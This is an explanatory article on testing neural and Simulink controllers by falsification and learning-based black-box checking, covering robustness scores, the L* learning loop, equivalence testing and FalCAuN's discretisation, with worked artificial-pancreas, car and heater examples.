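# Black-box checking and learning-based falsification of neural controllers

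## What is being tested, and what counts as a failure?

Black-box checking tests a system that the tester can run but cannot analyse from the inside. A learning program builds a small state machine from recorded runs of the system. A second program, a model checker, searches everything that machine can do for behaviour that breaks a requirement, and the tester then tries whatever it finds on the real system. The method comes from software testing, and researchers have since applied it to simulated physical systems such as car transmissions, and to neural controllers, which are trained neural networks that read sensor values and set the control inputs of a physical process.

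Falsification is the general term for searching for an input that makes a system violate a requirement. Most falsification tools search by numerical optimisation, without learning a state machine. With or without a learned state machine, the tester needs a system to run and a requirement precise enough for a computer to check.

### The controller and the process it controls

An artificial pancreas is an example of such a system. It automates insulin dosing for people with type-1 diabetes, who cannot produce insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. In *Towards a Verified Artificial Pancreas*, Cameron, Fainekos and colleagues describe a design in which a controller reads a glucose sensor every five minutes and computes an infusion rate, which a pump holds until the next reading. The insulin lowers the patient's glucose, the sensor detects the change, and the controller responds. Meals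 and sensor errors disturb this loop. Too much insulin can cause seizures, coma or death, while too little leaves glucose high, which damages the kidneys, eyes and nerves over time.

A neural controller replaces a fixed formula with a trained network. The one in *Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (2025) takes glucose and insulin averages going back four hours, plus the carbohydrates eaten, and outputs a dose. The patient is also simulated. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Type 1 Diabetes Blood Glucose Control* (2020) describes the UVa/Padova simulator as a set of differential equations with profiles for 30 virtual children, adolescents and adults. It reports that the simulator was the first computer model the US Food and Drug Administration accepted in place of preclinical trials for certain insulin treatments.

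The system under test is this whole simulated loop, including both the network and the patient. Its inputs are external (meals and sensor errors), and its output is the patient's glucose over time. Testing the network alone could miss failures because insulin keeps acting long after the pump delivers it. Each dose could look sensible for the current reading, and the patient could still be in danger some hours later.

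Testers may treat the whole system as a black box even when they have the network's weights, partly because of its scale. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2021) note in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* that complexity often rules out formal verification, meaning a mathematical proof covering every possible run, and that trying an unfinished controller in the real world can be dangerous. (A cyber-physical system is software coupled to a physical process.) Non-linearity makes the proof harder still. When Cameron and colleagues wrote in 2015, the best symbolic tools could handle only linear controllers and linear processes, while their patient model alone had ten state variables in non-linear equations. Many models also exist only as executable programs. Engineers build them in Simulink, a graphical modelling environment whose exact semantics change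 from version to version, so even specifying what a model means is a large job.

A neural controller is also hard to analyze. *Precise Insulin Delivery for Artificial Pancreas* (2025) reports impressive results in the nominal case for an insulin controller trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a reward). It also says that nobody can study the controller's stability as they would a classical controller's, which makes it hard to trust. Running the loop avoids these difficulties, but repeated simulation covers only a small part of a large system's possible behavior, and Cameron and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematical guarantees are very weak.

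### The falsification problem

Waga (2020), in *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Robustness-Guided Black-Box Checking*, states the problem in a form that most of the field uses. A system M turns an input signal σ into an output signal M(σ), where a signal is a list of values over time. Given a requirement φ on the output, the task is to find a violating input, which is a σ such that M(σ) violates φ.

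An input that violates the specification φ proves that the system can fail, and anyone can rerun it to confirm the failure. An unsuccessful search doesn't prove that the system satisfies φ, because the search may have missed a violation. The result also depends on how φ is written. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) points out that falsification needs manually designed specifications, which mostly concern safety. The search won't detect a failure that φ doesn't cover, even if it occurs in every run.

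### Requirements about time

A requirement might be that a car's speed is always below 120, that the car eventually reaches fourth gear, or that a levitating magnet returns to its target position within two seconds whenever it strays. Each of these concerns a whole run, so a formula about a single moment cannot express it.

Linear temporal logic (LTL) handles this for runs made of discrete steps. *Efficient Robust Monitoring for STL* (Donzé, Ferrère and Maler, 2013) traces LTL to a 1977 paper by Pnueli. In LTL, certain basic facts are true or false at each step, and operators connect the steps. If p stands for "speed below 120", then □p ("always p") means that p holds at every step from now on. ◇q ("eventually q") means that q holds now or at some later step. Bounds restrict an operator to a window, so the third requirement becomes □(a → ◇[0,2] b), with a for "off target" and b for "on target".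 LTL also has a "next step" operator and "p until q", which can be used to define both □ and ◇.

Signal temporal logic (STL) keeps LTL's operators but replaces its basic facts with comparisons on real-valued signals, such as speed < 120. STL can use continuous time, with windows measured in seconds, but Waga uses a discrete-time version in which the tester samples the signals at a constant rate and windows are measured in samples. A discrete-time STL formula is also an LTL formula whose basic facts are comparisons. Black-box checking relies on this because its model checker works on LTL.

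Requirements in actual use are more detailed than their plain-language versions. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) lists the falsification benchmarks from ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition between verification and testing tools. The speed requirement in these benchmarks covers only the first 20 seconds. In the magnet benchmark, a neural network has to hold a levitating magnet at a reference position between 1 and 3, which the tester can change during the run. The tolerance is 0.005 plus 3% of the reference value, or 0.065 when the reference is 2. Whenever the magnet is outside this tolerance, a full second within tolerance must begin no more than two seconds later.

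A tester only sees runs that stop, and such a run cannot always show that a requirement has been violated. If the speed reaches 125 after nine seconds, the run has violated "always below 120", whatever happens afterwards. But if the requirement is "eventually fourth gear", with no deadline, a car that has stayed in third might still change up in the next second. A requirement is a safety requirement if every run that violates it has already done so irreparably after some finite time. In *Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata*, Boker, Henzinger and colleagues (2023) explain that a finite beginning of a run can always expose a violation of a safety property but never of a liveness property, such as "eventually fourth gear".

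Adding a deadline can turn a liveness requirement into a safety requirement. Henzinger (1992), in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, observed that a response at some unspecified time is a standard example of liveness, but a response within a fixed time has many characteristics of safety. Ouaknine and Worrell, in *Safety Metric Temporal Logic is Fully Decidable*, likewise place time-bounded response in the safety part of a timed logic, along with "always". The magnet requirement therefore counts as safety, since three seconds after a deviation the tester knows whether the magnet settled in time. Waga's method accepts only safety requirements, but this excludes little in practice because an engineer who wants something to happen usually has a deadline in mind.

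### Robustness: how far from failing

A true-or-false verdict gives a search little guidance. A run in which glucose falls to a minimum of 56 and one in which it never drops below 100 both satisfy "always above 55", but only the first is close to a violation and therefore useful for deciding where to search next. Robustness replaces the verdict with a number that is positive when the run satisfies the requirement and negative when it violates it. The robustness of a formula φ at step k, written ρ(φ, k), is defined recursively by assigning a number to each comparison at each step and combining these numbers as the formula combines the comparisons.

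| Formula | Robustness at step k | In words |
|---|---|---|
| y > c | y(k) − c | margin above the limit |
| y < c | c − y(k) | margin below the limit |
| not φ | −ρ(φ, k) | the sign flips |
| φ or ψ | max of ρ(φ, k) and ρ(ψ, k) | the better of the two |
| always φ | min of ρ(φ, m) over all steps m in the window | the worst moment |
| φ until ψ | max over steps l in the window of the smaller of ρ(ψ, l) and the min of ρ(φ, m) for m from k to l | the best moment for ψ to take over from φ |

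"And" takes the smaller of two values, and "eventually" takes the best moment in its window.

Take "glucose always above 55", in milligrams per decilitre, and two short runs of five readings each.

| | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 | Reading 4 | Reading 5 | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A, glucose | 90 | 72 | 61 | 58 | 66 | |
| Run A, minus 55 | 35 | 17 | 6 | 3 | 11 | **+3** |
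| Run B, glucose | 90 | 70 | 57 | 51 | 60 | |
| Run B, minus 55 | 35 | 15 | 2 | −4 | 5 | **−4** |

The comparison rule gives the margins, and "always" picks the smallest. Run A passes by 3 and run B fails by 4.

The third plain requirement, "whenever a, then b within two seconds", is the same as "always: not a, or b at some point in the next two seconds". Here "a" means that the magnet is off target and "b" that it is within tolerance. Suppose the tolerance is 0.065 and the magnet's distance from the target, read once a second, is 0.02, 0.10, 0.08, 0.04, and 0.04 from then on. At the second reading, "not a" scores −0.035. Over that reading and the next two, "b" scores −0.035, −0.015 and +0.025, and "eventually" takes the highest of these. The "or" then takes the higher of −0.035 and +0.025, which is +0.025. No other moment scores lower, so the run passes with a robustness of +0.025. If the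 fourth reading had been 0.07, the highest "b" score in the window would have been −0.005, and the run would have failed with a robustness of −0.005.

Donzé and colleagues prove that a run satisfies the requirement if this number is above zero and violates it if the number is below zero. A value of exactly zero leaves the result undecided. They also prove that the number's size gives a margin, so any other run whose readings always differ from run A's by less than 3 must also satisfy the glucose requirement. Their algorithm for computing the number has a running time proportional to the length of the signal, so scoring adds little to the simulation time.

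Because "always" keeps only the worst moment, a run that touches 58 once and a run that stays at 58 for an hour both score +3. When the requirement has no end time, a run's score could also fall if the run continued. Run A, for example, might drop below 55 at a sixth reading. Waga therefore computes an interval for each finite run, covering the scores that any continuation might produce. For run A, the interval goes from minus infinity to 3. For run B, the upper end is −4, which is below zero, so every continuation violates the requirement.

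### Searching by optimisation

Robustness turns the search for a violating input into a minimisation problem. The tester looks for the input with the lowest score and stops at the first score below zero. *S-TaLiRo*, by Annapureddy, Liu and colleagues, describes an early version of this method, and later tools have followed the same basic approach.

The tester begins by reducing the input signal to a few numbers, because an arbitrary signal has infinitely many values. These are usually control points, which are values at fixed times, with a rule for filling in the signal between them. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) uses seven control points for the throttle and three for the brake in the car benchmark, spread evenly over 50 seconds, so an input is a list of ten numbers. The program simulates the car on each list, computes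 the robustness of the output, and passes the score to an optimiser, which picks the next list to try.

For the speed requirement, the robustness is 120 minus the highest speed in the first 20 seconds. With full throttle at the first three control points, none afterwards and no brake, the car peaks at 119.6 in that window. The robustness is +0.42, so the input narrowly satisfies the requirement, although the car passes 120 shortly after the window closes. With full throttle throughout, the car reaches 120.2 at 20 seconds and the robustness is −0.21, so this input violates the requirement.

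The optimiser cannot use ordinary gradient descent, because nested min and max operations give the score kinks and many local minima, and the simulator provides no formula to differentiate. The usual choices are methods that need only inputs and scores, such as simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse candidate to escape a local minimum, or genetic algorithms, which mix and mutate good candidates. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues use a large language model as the optimiser. All these methods can find only failures that the chosen control points can represent. Under one of the competition's two input formats, the magnet's reference signal consists of exactly three constant segments, so no optimiser can find a failure that needs a fourth.

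Cameron and colleagues tested their insulin controller on simulated nights and found a violation of one requirement but not of another. The search varied about 130 numbers: the time and size of dinner and of a snack, the patient's own mealtime doses, and an error of up to 20 mg/dl on each sensor reading. For the requirement that glucose stay at or below 350 mg/dl, the search took under five seconds to find a night that peaked at 472, a robustness of −122. For the requirement that glucose stay at or above 70, three search methods running in parallel for nearly 3,200 seconds found no violation. Plain random sampling found the lowest value, about 75, ahead of the two optimisers.

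After those 3,200 seconds, the tester has chiefly one near miss. Cameron and colleagues value it because it shows the designer how close the search came and suggests a slightly stricter requirement that the system would fail. But the minimum may be 75, or it may be well below 70 in a region the search never entered, and the score does not show which. Waga counts this among the big problems of the approach.

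Waga also objects that each search starts afresh. The optimiser learns from earlier runs within a search, but discards them when the requirement changes. Engineers often have a loose intention and several candidate formulas for it, and one of Waga's benchmarks consists of nine versions of "speed always below p", with p running from 100 to 120. A tester could store the old runs and score them again under each new formula, but this only finds a violation if one of the inputs already tried happens to cause it. Runs are also slow. A driving simulator works at roughly the speed of real time, and Khandait and colleagues mention models that take hours for a single simulation. Black-box checking fits a state machine to the runs. The state machine predicts the system's output on new inputs and can be reused for the next requirement.

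## How does black-box checking work?

Black-box checking began as a way to test software whose design the tester has never seen. Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis (1999; journal version 2002) considered a customer deciding whether to accept a finished product, and an engineer checking one feature, such as call waiting, in a telephone switch with millions of lines of code. Model checking requires somebody to write a model of the system, and testing usually compares the system itself with a detailed design, which the customer does not have. *Black Box Checking* proposed building the missing model from test runs.

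The method assumes that the tester knows the possible inputs and can reset the system to its one initial state before each run. It also assumes that the system is deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same outputs. Peled and colleagues further assume an upper bound on the number of states. The tester doesn't need this bound for a safety requirement, because a violation that occurs on the real system is an error however many states the system has. Without the bound, though, a search that finds no violation proves less.

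Peled and colleagues check every intermediate model as soon as the learner produces it, because they thought it wasteful to learn the whole system before model-checking it. If the requirement is that a certain error signal never appears, the tester has no reason to finish the model before looking for that signal. *Quick Bug Detection through Black-Box Checking* (Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that the large majority of applications instead run the model checker only once, on the final model, which takes many more runs to find the same bugs.

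A second line of research reached much the same method from the theory of testing. Rahman and Eisty (2025), in *Beyond Pass/Fail*, trace it to Weyuker's doctoral research in the early 1980s, which treated testing as a form of inference. Budd and Angluin argued in 1982 that a set of tests is adequate if a model inferred from those tests alone is equivalent to the program. In 2004 Karl Meinke applied the idea to numerical programs, using pieces of polynomials as the model. Meinke and Sindhu (2011), in *Incremental Learning-Based Testing for Reactive Systems*, moved to state machines and temporal logic, and tried the method on a cruise controller with 8 states and a lift with 38. Meinke calls the approach learning-based testing, which Pellen and colleagues concede may be the better name. In the lecture *LBT for Procedural and Reactive Systems*, Meinke (2015) describes it as "Model based testing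 without a model" and points out that the standard learning algorithm is designed to produce a complete model, whereas a tester wants usable partial models early.

### Learning a state machine from runs

For example, a heater controller might read one of two inputs at each step, a (rest) or b (ask for heat). It outputs H if the heater is on during that step and L if it is off. The requirement is "never three H in a row". The controller outputs L for every rest and H for every request, except that after two H in a row it outputs L for the next request. Because of a programming error, this cut-off works only once per run. The tester knows only the two inputs, the two outputs and the requirement.

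The learner tries to describe this system as a Mealy machine, a finite state machine that emits one output for each input it reads. One of its states is the initial state. When the machine reads input i in state q, the function δ(q, i) gives the next state and λ(q, i) gives the output.

A state represents what the system remembers about its past. Two input sequences lead to the same state if every continuation produces the same outputs after both. No learner can try every continuation. Leucker explains in *Learning meets Verification* that most learning algorithms treat two sequences as equivalent until they find a continuation that distinguishes them. Dana Angluin published the standard algorithm, L\*, in 1987 for machines that only accept or reject a sequence. The version for Mealy machines records outputs instead.

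The learner keeps a table with a row for each prefix and a column for each suffix. A prefix is an input sequence that starts from reset and represents a candidate state, and a suffix is a continuation that might distinguish two states. To fill a cell, the learner resets the system, runs the prefix and then the suffix, and records the outputs during the suffix. Each run is a membership query. For the heater, the learner starts with the empty prefix and the two single inputs as suffixes, then adds a row for each one-step extension of the prefix.

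| Prefix | then a | then b |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | L | H |
| a | L | H |
| b | L | H |

All three rows are equal, so the learner has no evidence for more than one state. Before building a machine, it checks that the table is closed and consistent. The table is closed if extending any candidate state by one input always leads to a row that already belongs to a candidate state. It is consistent if any two prefixes with equal rows still have equal rows after the same input is appended to both. If the table is not closed, the learner makes the unmatched extension a candidate state. If it is not consistent, the learner adds a suffix that separates the two prefixes.

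This table passes both checks, so the learner builds the hypothesis from it. Each distinct row becomes a state, and the row of the empty prefix is the initial state. The row of a prefix extended by an input gives the state that input leads to. Here the hypothesis has a single state, which outputs L for a and H for b, and both inputs lead back to it.

Learning is much easier when the learner can choose its own runs. Finding the smallest machine that fits a fixed collection of recorded runs is NP-complete, so no efficient general method for it is known. A learner that can ask for new runs needs at most on the order of k·n²·m membership queries, where k is the number of inputs, n the number of states and m the length of the longest disagreement it receives. A disagreement is an input sequence on which the hypothesis and the real system give different outputs. Leucker also notes that each new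 hypothesis has more states than the last, so the learner needs at most n of them.

### The loop

Black-box checking alternates between the learner, a model checker and the real system:

1. The learner runs the system until its table is closed and consistent, and builds a hypothesis.
2. The model checker searches the hypothesis for a predicted violation, an input on which the hypothesis breaks the requirement.
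3. If there is one, the tester runs it on the real system. If the real outputs break the requirement too, the tester reports the violation and stops. If they don't, the prediction is spurious and the input is a disagreement. The learner uses it to improve the table, and the loop returns to step 1.
4. If there is no predicted violation, the tester runs an equivalence test, which is a search for any disagreement between the hypothesis and the real system. A disagreement sends the loop back to step 1. If the test finds none, the tester stops and reports that it found no violation.

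The model checker can cover runs of every length because it only has to track two things, the state of the hypothesis and the progress towards a violation. For the heater, the progress is the number of H's in a row so far, from 0 to 3, and 3 is a violation. A hypothesis with four states allows at most 16 combinations of state and count. A search that visits each combination once therefore covers everything the hypothesis can do, and if it reaches a count of 3, the path it took is the predicted violation. In the experiments of Pellen and colleagues, model checking took 9% of the running time on average, even though the systems under test were small simulated machines that respond almost instantly. The share would be smaller with a slow physical simulator.

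Liveness requirements, such as "eventually fourth gear", make step 3 harder. A predicted violation ends in a cycle that the hypothesis can repeat forever without reaching fourth gear, but no test can run forever. Peled and colleagues repeat the cycle more times than the system has states. Some state must then occur twice at the same point in the cycle, so the real system could also repeat the cycle forever. This argument fails if the assumed bound on the number of states is too low, so Pellen and colleagues check only safety requirements.

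### The heater, step by step

The model checker starts with the one-state hypothesis. In this hypothesis every b gives H, so the shortest predicted violation is bbb, with outputs HHH. The tester runs bbb on the real controller and gets HHL, because the cut-off works the first time. The predicted violation is spurious, but the mismatch shows the learner that its hypothesis is wrong.

The learner now adds the suffixes of bbb as columns, except b, which is already there. The row for prefix b no longer matches the row for the empty prefix, because the input bb gives HL after b and HH from the start. The prefix b becomes a second candidate state, bb a third, and bbb a fourth.

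| State | Prefix | then a | then b | then bb | then bbb | a leads to | b leads to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (empty) | L | H | HH | HHL | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | b | L | H | HL | HLH | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | bb | L | L | LH | LHH | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | bbb | L | H | HH | HHH | 4 | 4 |

The extensions a, ba and bba all have the same row as state 1, and bbba and bbbb have the same row as state 4, so the table is closed. The machine is an exact copy of the controller. States 1 to 3 count the H's before the cut-off, and state 4 represents the controller after its only cut-off.

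The model checker searches this hypothesis and finds the input word bbbbbb, with predicted outputs HHLHHH. The real controller gives the same outputs, so the tester reports a violation. This is the only violation among the 64 input words of length six, because the cut-off must happen before three H's in a row can occur. The cut-off takes three requests, and the three H's take three more.

The real controller had already produced this violation before the model checker predicted it, because the learner runs bbbbbb to fill the cell in row bbb and column bbb. To catch such cases, Pellen and colleagues add a runtime monitor that checks every run against the requirement, whatever the run's purpose, so the tester can stop as soon as a violation occurs. The earlier model check was still useful, because its spurious prediction bbb led the learner to that part of the table. The whole search takes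 14 short runs if the learner reuses the outputs recorded along the way. Fourteen random words of length six would include bbbbbb about one time in five.

The search also depended on how the learner used the disagreement. Angluin's original rule adds the prefixes of bbb as rows, and the consistency check then forces the columns bb and bbb, with the same result. But adding every suffix can bloat the table if disagreements are long. Isberner and Steffen (2014), in *An Abstract Framework for Counterexample Analysis in Active Automata Learning*, recall Rivest and Schapire's result that a single suffix is enough to guarantee progress, and that a binary search can find it with few extra queries. For the heater, this suffix is bb. With only the columns a, b and bb, the rows for bbb and the empty prefix are equal, and the hypothesis has three states. It cuts the heat every time, so the model checker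 finds no violation of the requirement, and the fault stays hidden until an equivalence test happens to try bbbbbb.

### When the hypothesis passes

Now suppose the cut-off works twice and fails from the third time on. As before, the one-state hypothesis predicts bbb, the real run gives HHL, and the learner adds the columns bb and bbb. Because the cut-off now works a second time, the controller gives HHL again on the three requests after bbb. The row for bbb therefore equals the row for the empty prefix, even with the new columns. The hypothesis has three states, and the model checker finds no violation.

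Only the equivalence test can find the fault now. The shortest word on which the hypothesis and the real controller differ is nine b's in a row, where the hypothesis gives HHLHHLHHL and the controller gives HHLHHLHHH. Each of the two working cut-offs uses up three requests, and the three H's at the end need three more, so no other word of length nine reveals the fault. A random word of length nine therefore has a one in 512 chance of revealing it. The three H's at the end are themselves a violation, so a runtime monitor would report them immediately.

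Peled and colleagues use an equivalence test that Vasilevskii and Chow developed independently in the 1970s. It requires an assumed upper bound n on the number of states in the real system. If the hypothesis has m states, the tester runs every word made of three parts: a prefix that reaches some state of the hypothesis, any sequence of up to n − m + 1 inputs, and a suffix that distinguishes states of the hypothesis. If the real system has at most n states, these words will expose any disagreement between it and the hypothesis.

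For the three-state heater hypothesis, the prefixes are the empty word, b and bb, and the single suffix bb separates all three states. The real controller has seven states: three for each working cut-off and one for the time after both. With a bound of seven, the middle part can have up to five inputs. The first two parts then produce 127 different words, and one of the longest, seven b's, reveals the fault when followed by the suffix bb. With a bound of six, the longest run of b's is eight, and the tests miss the fault. The strategy of Peled and colleagues starts with a bound equal to the size of the hypothesis and raises it one state at a time, so it would miss the fault at bounds of three to six and find it at seven.

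The number of words grows exponentially with the difference between the assumed size and the size of the hypothesis. If the controller had ten inputs instead of two, the middle part alone could take 111,111 forms. At 50 seconds per run, trying each form once would take about 64 days. Building a hypothesis from a table and model-checking it take very little time, so the equivalence test is the bottleneck.

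No testing strategy removes this difficulty in general, as Peled and colleagues prove with machines they call combination locks. A combination lock is a chain of states with a fault at the end. In each state, one input moves the machine forward and every other input sends it back to the start. The lock behaves like a machine with no fault until the tester enters the exact combination, so with p inputs and n states, any strategy may need on the order of pⁿ⁻¹ steps.

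The heater is a milder case than such locks. A rest resets the controller's count to zero but doesn't undo an earlier cut-off. In one long run with inputs chosen by coin flips, three requests in a row take 14 steps on average, so the faulty heater takes about 42 steps to show its third H. A true lock whose combination is nine b's would take 1,022. The tester who tried random words of length nine missed the fault mainly because the runs were too short. A single random run of 200 steps would almost certainly expose it.

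Peled and colleagues also prove that for almost all machines whose transitions have randomly chosen next states and outputs, a test of moderate length finds an error if there is one. It is unclear how much this should reassure someone testing a controller, because engineers deliberately build in counters, timers and cut-offs. A fault behind one of these takes a particular sequence of inputs to trigger, unlike a fault in a random machine.

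### Starting from an old model

Testers often already have a model that describes an earlier version of the system or contains a designer's mistake. In *Adaptive Model Checking*, Groce, Peled and Yannakakis use such a model to avoid some of the equivalence tests. They first model-check the old model and run any predicted violation on the current system. If the violation does not occur, they start the learner with a table whose rows come from prefixes that reach each state of the old model and whose columns come from suffixes that tell its states apart. The learner fills in every cell with new runs on the current system, so an error in the old model slows learning but cannot make the recorded outputs wrong. If the old model is still correct, either the prefixes or the suffixes alone are enough for the learner to rebuild the machine without any equivalence tests.

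For the heater with two working cut-offs, the old table would be useful after a repair. Six b's is the shortest suffix that separates the controller's starting state from its state after one cut-off. Running it after the prefix bbb gives nine b's, so the learner would automatically repeat the input that exposed the fault.

Groce and colleagues tried the idea on two versions of a protocol that keeps copies of data consistent across a computer's memory caches. One version had 529 states and the other had 136. They altered the model they gave the learner and chose two requirements that the real system violates. The times below are for black-box checking from scratch and for the adaptive method with both the old prefixes and suffixes.

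| System | Requirement | From scratch | From the altered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 529 states | first | 1,234 s | 195 s |
| 529 states | second | 934 s | 198 s |
| 136 states | first | 913 s | 7 s |
| 136 states | second | 13,917 s | 7 s |

The adaptive method was faster every time, by a factor of about five in the closest case. But the comparison favoured it, because the alteration left the number of states unchanged and the old model was close to the truth. Starting from scratch also produced a shorter violating input for the first requirement on the larger system. It learned 258 states and found an input of 90 steps, while the adaptive method learned 489 states and found one of 211 steps. A shorter input makes it easier for a tester to work out what went wrong.

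How much an old model helps depends on what has changed. If a transition has disappeared, the learner detects this as soon as it tries that input. New features are harder to detect, because the old suffixes were chosen to separate the old states and may not separate the new ones. If they don't, the tester needs the time-consuming equivalence test. The worst case Groce and colleagues give is a system that works exactly as before but now requires a security code first. To the designer, almost nothing has changed, but none of the old prefixes reaches its state any longer, and the learner has to find the code before it can use the old model.

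## How is a continuous system made finite enough to learn?

The heater controller has two inputs, two outputs and a clock that moves in whole steps, so the learner can try every input after every candidate state. In a car, the driver can set the throttle anywhere between 0 and 100 and change it at any moment, and the speed is a real number. The learner could never close its table, because every candidate state would have infinitely many one-step extensions.

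FalCAuN, Waga's tool for black-box checking of Simulink models, makes time, inputs and outputs discrete before learning starts. It changes the inputs only at fixed time steps and picks their values from a short list. The learner receives only each output's position relative to the thresholds in the requirement.

Khandait and colleagues give the settings FalCAuN used in the 2026 competition. For the car transmission, a step lasts 2 seconds, the throttle can be 0, 50 or 100, and the brake can be 0 or 325, its maximum. Each pair of values is one input symbol, so there are six. A 30-second run has 15 steps, which gives 6¹⁵, or about 470 billion, possible input sequences. Trying them all at one second per simulation would take about 15,000 years. The learner needs far fewer runs because it merges sequences into states.

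| Model | Step | Allowed values | Symbols | Run | Input sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car transmission | 2 s | throttle 0, 50, 100; brake 0, 325 | 6 | 30 s | 4.7 × 10¹¹ |
| Five cars in a line | 5 s | throttle 0, 1; brake 0, 1 | 4 | 100 s | 1.1 × 10¹² |
| Steam condenser | 1 s | 3.99, 4.00, 4.01 | 3 | 35 s | 5.0 × 10¹⁶ |
| Pacemaker | 0.5 s | 50, 60, 70, 80, 90 | 5 | 10 s | 9.5 × 10¹³ |

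The length of the step affects the number of possible input sequences more than the number of input values does. In his first experiments on the car, Waga used only four symbols (throttle 0 or 100, brake 0 or 325) but 30 steps, which gives about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ sequences. The 2026 settings add a throttle value but use fewer, longer steps, so they give about 2.5 million times fewer sequences.

The model checker limits how short a step can be, because shorter steps make the formula larger. LTL measures time in steps, so "within 30 seconds" becomes "now, or at one of the next six steps" when a step lasts 5 seconds. If a step lasted 0.01 seconds, the interval at which the competition samples its models, the same phrase would cover 3,000 steps. For each model, FalCAuN's entry used the shortest step that kept the formula small enough for its model checker, LTSmin.

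### The mappers

Two mappers translate between the symbols and the system's real values. The input mapper I turns each input symbol into one value for each system input. The output mapper O takes the output values at one step and returns the set of conditions they satisfy, such as "speed is below 35". For a sequence w of input symbols, a membership query on the system M returns O(M(I(w))), with both mappers applied step by step. The user chooses the symbols and writes both mappers.

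One of the competition's requirements for the car is that if the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds, the speed must stay below 35 for the first 4 seconds. Its constants, 3,000 and 35, serve as thresholds and give four output symbols: P (both below), Q (only the speed below), R (neither below) and S (only the engine below). The input symbols e, c and a stand for full, half and no throttle, all without the brake. The learner queries the sequence eeca. The speeds and engine readings here are invented for illustration.

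| Time | Learner sends | Throttle, brake | Speed | Engine | Learner receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | e | 100, 0 | 0 | 1,000 | P |
| 2 s | e | 100, 0 | 28 | 3,900 | Q |
| 4 s | c | 50, 0 | 46 | 3,400 | R |
| 6 s | a | 0, 0 | 44 | 2,100 | S |

The learner records that eeca gives PQRS and fills in its table as it did for the heater. The simulator works with continuous signals throughout. FalCAuN joins the input values with straight lines between steps, so here the throttle falls steadily from 100 to 50 between seconds 2 and 4.

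Each extra threshold or signal multiplies the number of output symbols. FalCAuN's *Obsolete CLI interface*, a documentation page for the tool's older command line, gives an example in which the thresholds 10 and 40 split one signal into three bands and the thresholds 0, 50 and 100 split another into four, forming a grid of 12 cells. The competition's ten requirements for the car use four speed thresholds, two engine speed thresholds and four gears, so testing all ten at once could involve up to 60 output symbols. FalCAuN can also merge cells that make no difference to the requirement, which reduces the number of simulations needed.

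Some requirements compare two signals, such as the positions of neighbouring cars. A separate grid on each signal cannot express the distance between the cars, so the user first has to define that distance as its own signal.

Both mappers are stateless, so they translate a symbol the same way whatever came before it. Waga chose this for simplicity. Earlier researchers who learned models of communication protocols used small state machines as mappers, so the translations could depend on the history. The input mapper also assigns each symbol a single value, not a range. If "half throttle" could mean anything from 40 to 60, the same sequence of symbols could produce different outputs on different runs, and there would be no consistent machine to learn.

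### What the method assumes about the system

Resetting before every query is easy on a simulator, but on a physical car it would mean stopping the car and letting the engine cool. Always starting from the same state also rules out some searches. In the competition's F-16 benchmark, an automatic system has to keep an aircraft from hitting the ground, and the tester chooses only the starting roll, pitch and yaw. The benchmark has no input over time, so the learner has nothing to vary unless the tester turns the starting angles into a first input symbol. FalCAuN's competition settings do not cover this benchmark.

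A simulator also makes determinism easy to achieve. According to FalCAuN's documentation page *Class SimulinkModel*, the tool runs Simulink with a fixed internal time step, which the user sets separately from the input signal's step. Repeating a query then gives the same answer, as long as the model contains no random disturbance.

The assumption that a small finite machine can describe the system is harder to defend. Suppose one input sequence brings the car to a speed of 60 and another brings it to 61. Both speeds are below 120, so the learner receives the same symbol. At full throttle, the car would pass 120 slightly sooner from 61 than from 60, but the symbols would differ only if a reading fell between those two times. Since speed varies continuously, there may be no limit to the number of states that can be distinguished by applying further inputs. Khandait and colleagues accordingly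 describe the system as having "potentially infinite states", which the learned machine approximates.

For runs of limited length, an exact finite machine always exists, because it can have one state for every input sequence. For the car over 15 steps, that machine would need about 564 billion states, so it is more useful to ask whether a much smaller one is close enough.

Waga's experiments suggest that the learned machine keeps growing for as long as the search runs. One set of benchmarks varies the requirement "if the speed is below one limit, it stays below a higher limit for the next few seconds". With 18 versions, FalCAuN found violations of all of them within a few minutes, and its machines had about 45 states on average. With 36 versions, it found violations of 31, and the machines had about 1,900 states. The larger set's additional speed threshold accounts for some of the difference,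 but more of it probably comes from the five remaining requirements, which kept the search running until its four-hour limit. The size of a learned machine is therefore a poor guide to the size of the system.

The conference poster *FalCAuN* (Waga, 2024) lists "the target system can be modelled with a Mealy machine" as an assumption behind any formal guarantee. Waga's earlier paper says that the conditions for a proof of correctness do not hold in most applications to physical systems, and it uses black-box checking only for testing.

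### Failures that need other input values

FalCAuN can generate only the input signals that can be built from its symbols. Waga compared it with Breach, an optimisation tool that chooses real-valued inputs, and noted that Breach might be able to find violations of some requirements that FalCAuN cannot.

The competition may contain an example. Besides the 4-second requirement above, there are two others: a car whose engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute must not reach a speed of 50 within 8 seconds or 65 within 20. Violating these requires accelerating hard while keeping the engine speed low. The team behind another tool, ATheNA, studied the model and set their search to aim for an average throttle of about 45%. FalCAuN can only request a throttle of 0, 50 or 100, and it passes through other values only when moving between them. In 2026 it reported violations of the 4-second and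 20-second requirements in all ten trials but never of the 8-second one, which random sampling over the full throttle range violated in all ten. The missing throttle values are a likely cause, although the 2-second steps could also be responsible.

A tester can add input values, but adding throttle settings of 25 and 75 would raise the number of symbols from six to ten and the number of 30-second sequences from 4.7 × 10¹¹ to 10¹⁵. The bound on the learner's membership queries grows far more slowly, in proportion to the number of symbols, if the machine stays the same size. However, new input values tend to bring the car into new states, which may make the machine larger. Waga expected a trade-off between the amount of computation and the range of signals covered, and left the choice of good input values to future work. His 2024 poster still lists support for numeric inputs as a future direction.

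### Failures between the steps

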